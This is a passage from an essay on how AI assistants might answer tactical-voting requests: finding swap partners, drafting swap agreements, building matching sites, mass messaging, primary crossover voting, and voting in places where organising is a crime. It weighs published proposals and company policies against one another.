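The last step matters more in a close race. If B and C are almost level, only the voter can weigh a small tactical advantage against her preference between them. A knowledgeable friend would also give her the numbers and leave the choice to her.

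### A knowledgeable friend

In *Use AI This Election*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for a more helpful assistant. Before California's June 2026 primary, he described himself to Claude as a centrist liberal, named three favourite political writers and went through the races. He says AI speeds up an hour of research on local races, and that people who never did that research might now start. He doesn't think it can decide better than he can.

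Robert Siebelink, who used Claude to choose a candidate for governor of California, said it felt like chatting over coffee with a political expert. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell, gave an AI model an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends more involved in local politics endorsed his reasoning.

This position respects voters' right to take advice from anyone they like. It also compares the assistant with what people would otherwise do, and as Velez pointed out, few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office.

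The main objection is that an assistant isn't much like a friend. You usually know your friends' politics. A friend who gets the polls wrong also misleads only a few people, whereas an assistant can repeat its mistake to everyone who asks. Rand also warned that AI tends to mirror users' biases, so a voter may become more confident without being better informed.

In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Marie Erikson (2026) proposes a way to reduce those risks without a ban. She reports that before the May 2026 local elections, one in seven British voters were open to using chatbots to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. Like Atkinson and Saproza, she thinks chatbots can reach people who don't use traditional voting aids, because a chatbot can start from what a person knows and cares about. She thinks Brazil's court was right to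 act but went too far with its ban.

Erikson proposes three measures. Platforms, including chatbots, would have to show when and how a political advert was targeted. AI companies would have to write internal policies on voting advice. Independent auditors would then check the policies, the safeguards and the quality of the advice. She would prefer a politically independent agency to oversee the audits, and universities or civil society groups would do them until one exists. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would report them, as they did when the Dutch data protection authority published its tests.

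Audits could miss a lot, because auditors find only the problems they test for and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Nobody has yet systematically tested tactical advice. Rules on adverts can also have side effects. Erikson notes that big platforms stopped carrying political adverts in the EU after the EU introduced similar disclosure rules. Their withdrawal also affects small groups with honest tactical advice.

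For tactical questions, the friend's approach with outside audits seems best, because the voter has already chosen her aim and others can check the answer. Simon's caution makes more sense for the open question "Who should I vote for?", where a poor match is much harder to spot.

### Ten requests compared

The table applies the three positions to ten requests. Neither Liberties nor Brazil's court has addressed vote swapping, so the "no personal advice" column extends their reasoning to it.

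| Request | No personal advice | Information only | Knowledgeable friend | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "How do I vote to stop this candidate?" | Refer elsewhere | Give the polls | Name the best candidate | Local evidence |
| 2. "Find me a swap partner" | Link to a service | Link to a service | Check the swap makes sense, then link | Consent, local law |
| 3. "Draft our swap agreement" | Help | Help | Help | No payment or proof |
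| 4. "Build a matching site" | Help, but recommend no candidates | Help, but recommend no candidates | Help | Honesty, data protection |
| 5. "I'll pay 20 dollars, with a photo of the ballot as proof" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Payment, proof of vote |
| 6. "Create fake partners to draw in the other side's voters" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Deception |
| 7. "Message 50,000 voters" | Refuse personalised appeals | Help with factual notices | Help if honest | Scale |
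| 8. A tactical question where organising is a crime | Refer elsewhere | Explain, with a warning | Warn, then help with the user's own vote | Risk to the user |
| 9. "Help me vote for the other party's weakest candidate in its primary" | Explain the rules | Give the rules and polls | Help where it's legal | Local law |
| 10. Trading votes in a union, company or online community | Check the rules | Check the rules | Check the rules, then help | The organisation's rules |

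### Stopping a candidate

An assistant should first find out where the user votes and whether she has a second choice. It should then name the strongest rival, give the date and source of the evidence, and mention what her favourite party would lose if she voted tactically.

Just before the Gorton and Denton by-election, for example, an assistant could have told a voter that two tactical voting sites recommended the Greens, but that the Greens' two-point lead in the latest poll was too small to rely on. Someone who only wanted to stop Reform had a slight reason to vote Green, but someone who much preferred Labour had no strong reason to switch.

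In Brazil, the TSE resolution prevents an assistant from answering. The assistant should say so, explain how the two rounds work and point to published polls. If it pretended not to know the answer, the voter might conclude that nobody knows it.

### Finding a partner and agreeing a swap

Before helping someone find a swap partner, an assistant should check that the swap would achieve something. If neither vote would be cast in a close race, the swap could only change the parties' vote totals. The assistant should also ask whether the user would vote tactically anyway, because in that case a swap would do nothing more to stop the candidate she dislikes.

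The assistant can then link to a vote-swapping service that is open for this election. It should tell the voter what personal details the service collects and that she will have to trust her swap partner to vote as agreed.

An assistant with millions of users may already have a suitable swap partner among them. A Labour supporter in Cheltenham and a Liberal Democrat in Warwick might both have asked it about tactical voting on the same day. It shouldn't introduce them unless both have signed up for that, because an introduction would reveal each person's politics to a stranger. For the same reason, an AI agent that looks for partners should contact only people who have said they want to swap.

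All three positions allow an assistant to draft a swap agreement, since the voters have already made their choices. A few sentences are enough: "I plan to vote Liberal Democrat in Cheltenham, and you plan to vote Labour in Warwick and Leamington. If either of us changes our mind, we'll say so before the other one votes. We won't exchange money or ballot photos."

The agreement should also say when each person will vote. Someone who votes by post two weeks early can't do anything if her partner pulls out later.

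Some users will want a stronger agreement, perhaps with a £100 penalty for anyone who breaks it. The assistant should advise against this, because it attaches money to a vote and can't work without proof of how people voted. Calling the note a contract would also falsely imply that a court would enforce it.

### Building a matching site

Most of the work on a matching site is ordinary programming, and an assistant should generally help with it. Early on, the assistant should ask which country the site is for, who will pay for it and whether it will favour a party, because campaign rules may apply. It should also suggest defaults such as deleting users' records soon after the election.

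An openly partisan site is acceptable, just as an openly partisan newspaper is. But an assistant shouldn't write code that secretly gives one party's supporters the best matches on a site presented as neutral, because that is deceptive.

Safeguards involve more judgement. An organiser may not want to verify phone numbers because verification puts people off. The assistant can point out the risk of fake accounts and then build the site anyway, since many small swapping groups have managed with little checking. But it should refuse to add a page where users upload photographs of their marked ballots, because that would make vote buying and intimidation easier.

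### Payment, proof and fake partners

An assistant should refuse to write or send an offer of 20 dollars for a vote, with a photo of the ballot as proof. Paying for votes is a crime in most democracies even without proof, and demanding a ballot photo would break secrecy laws in some places even if no money were offered. The assistant should explain this in a sentence or two and suggest an unpaid vote swap or volunteering instead.

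An assistant shouldn't refuse a request just because it mentions vote buying. A voter might write that her landlord has offered her 20 dollars for a photo of her ballot. She needs to know that she shouldn't accept, that she can still vote as she likes, and where she can report the offer. A refusal would withhold this information from someone the law is meant to protect.

A harder case is a user who wants help offering a 20-dollar donation to a food bank for each completed swap. The voters would not receive the money, but the offer would still put a price on votes and might count as payment under American law. The user should ask a lawyer before making it.

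Fake swap partners are an easier case. They are meant to trick people into giving up their votes, so an assistant should refuse to help create them, no matter which party would benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban this kind of deception.

Inventing swappers is sometimes acceptable, though. The developer of a matching site needs dummy accounts to test the software, and they are harmless as long as no real voter meets them. An assistant should also help an organiser who asks how an opponent might flood the site with fake partners, because the organiser is trying to protect the site's users.

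### Messaging 50,000 voters

Reasonable people disagree most about large campaigns. Suppose a volunteer wants to tell 50,000 voters that only Labour can beat the Conservative in their constituency. If the message led one in 100 of them to switch to Labour, the party would gain 500 votes, more than three times the margin by which it lost Kensington in 2019.

The case for helping is that campaigns already send individually tailored messages, and large parties can pay staff to write them, so an assistant would mainly help groups that can't. The case against is that the assistant would no longer be like a friend giving advice. It would be serving one user by trying to influence 50,000 people who didn't ask for its advice, and a friend couldn't write a different appeal to each of them.

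OpenAI bans this work, while Anthropic allows it if the messages are honest and don't hide that AI produced them. One reasonable compromise is to help write a single message for everyone that names its sponsor and appears on a public website. Journalists and opponents could then check it, which they can't easily do with 50,000 private versions. Showing voters how adverts were targeted, as Erikson proposes, would help for a similar reason.

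Even an assistant that accepts the whole task should ask what evidence supports the word "only". If the polls don't show that Labour is clearly the strongest challenger, the assistant should refuse to make that claim and offer a weaker one. It should also ask where the contact list came from and tell the volunteer to check the local rules on political messages.

### Where organising is a crime

In Russia and Hong Kong, the law and the danger depend on exactly what the user wants to do. In Hong Kong, for example, publishing a post that urges people to cast blank ballots could be a crime. An assistant can explain how officials there count blank ballots, but if a user asks for such a post, it should explain the danger before doing anything else and refuse to publish the post automatically.

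A Russian who asks which candidate is most likely to beat United Russia can vote for that candidate legally and in secret. The risk comes from the records she leaves. An assistant answering her should warn her early that her phone and chat history could expose her. It should not ask for her name or address, or suggest that she share a list of candidates with friends.

Some would say that the assistant should follow local law and refuse to help anyone organise. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from using Claude to break the laws of their jurisdiction, and a government can threaten a company's local staff. Others would say that by refusing, an AI company helps an authoritarian government suppress peaceful opposition. Both arguments have merit, and a company can't fully satisfy either side.

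Brazil's ban is easier for a company to follow. It restricts the company, so a voter who asks for a recommendation risks only a refusal. A Russian organiser could go to prison, so an assistant that helps without warning her could do her more harm than one that refuses. If the assistant refuses, it should say why and suggest that she contact a lawyer or human rights group she trusts. It should not imply that tactical voting is wrong.

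### Voting in the other party's primary

American parties usually choose their candidates in primary elections, and in some states any voter can vote in either party's primary. *Open primaries and crossover voting* distinguishes two tactics. "Hedging" means voting for the other party's moderate candidate, in case that party wins. "Raiding" means voting for its extreme candidate, usually in the hope that they will be easier to beat. A user who asks an assistant for help voting for the other party's weakest candidate is asking for help with raiding.

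Few voters cross over to vote in the other party's primary. Before Wisconsin's 2020 primary, about 5% of Republicans planned to vote in the Democratic contest and 2% of Democrats in the Republican one, according to Marquette University Law School's *Crossover voting is uncommon, even in Wisconsin’s wide-open primaries* (2023). Most of these voters probably just preferred one of the other party's candidates.

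The best-documented tactical cases look more like hedging. *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* describes an experiment with 83,800 people that Cohen and Markovits ran with a political committee. They encouraged New Hampshire voters who had no declared party but probably leaned Democratic to vote in the Republican primary. Turnout among those voters rose, and those who crossed over tended to support a more moderate candidate. Good Authority's *Democrats are voting in GOP primaries. Did they sink Madison Cawthorn?* concludes that enough people crossed over in a North Carolina primary to defeat Cawthorn, a controversial Republican congressman.

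Raiding can backfire even when it works as planned. Suppose the other party's moderate would have a 60% chance of beating your candidate in the general election and its extremist only a 40% chance, but you think the extremist would do twice as much harm in office. Helping the extremist win the nomination would then increase the expected harm.

| Nominee | Chance of winning | Harm if they win | Expected harm |
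|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Extremist | 40% | 20 | 8 |

Raiding raises your candidate's chances from 40% to 60% but leaves you worse off on average. With these chances, it makes sense only if the extremist would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as the moderate. A good answer would explain this and mention that a raider usually gives up her vote in her own party's primary.

The law varies by state. According to the League of Women Voters' *Lawson v. Hargett (formerly Ashe v. Hargett)*, Tennessee makes it a crime to vote in a party's primary unless you are a "bona fide" member or declare allegiance to the party and intend to affiliate with it. The state doesn't register voters by party or define a bona fide member, but it keeps a public record of which primary each person voted in.

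The law dates from 1972 and officials have rarely used it, The Independent reported, but polling places must now display warning signs. Judges dismissed two lawsuits against the law because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The League of Women Voters' *Tennessee Voters, LWVTN Refile Challenge...* says the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit included voters whom the authorities had targeted for prosecution.

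An assistant should therefore ask which state the user lives in before discussing tactics. In Tennessee it shouldn't help her make a false declaration of allegiance, and it should warn her that hedging could also be illegal. In Wisconsin it can help with either tactic.

Some people still object to raiding where it is legal, because it means choosing another party's nominee in the hope that the nominee loses. Others say that a party that invites everyone to vote can't complain about why they vote. An assistant can mention the objection briefly if the user asks for its view, but it shouldn't refuse to help with a lawful vote because it dislikes the user's motive.

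### Unions, companies and online communities

Whether vote trading is acceptable outside public elections depends mainly on the organisation's rules and on whom the voter represents. In a union election, two groups might agree to support one group's candidate for president and the other's for treasurer. If they announce the deal, it is ordinary politics, and an assistant can help them write it up, but it should ask who is paying for the campaign. American law forbids using an employer's resources to support a candidate for union office, so a worker who writes campaign messages on her company's ChatGPT account could give the losing side grounds to challenge the result.

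Shareholders can mostly vote in their own interests, but the rules on selling votes vary. New York forbids shareholders to sell a vote for anything of value, with some exceptions. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a Delaware judge held that buying a shareholder's vote isn't automatically illegal, though courts should check whether the deal cheats other shareholders. Anyone trading votes that could affect control of a company needs a lawyer.

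Company directors have less freedom to trade votes because they must act in the company's interests. Suppose one director offers to support a colleague's bonus if the colleague supports a takeover. Like jurors who trade verdicts, the two would be giving up their judgement on one question to get their way on another. An assistant shouldn't draft such a deal in secret, but it can help them look for a compromise to put openly to the whole board.

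Online communities have very different rules about voting. Reddit forbids users to form groups that vote together on posts. Wikipedia's editors try to decide by consensus and discourage people from recruiting supporters to a discussion. Some cryptocurrency projects openly let members pay each other for votes. An assistant should ask to see a community's rules before deciding whether to help, because it would be wrong to treat vote buying in those projects as a crime, but trading votes on Reddit could get a user banned.
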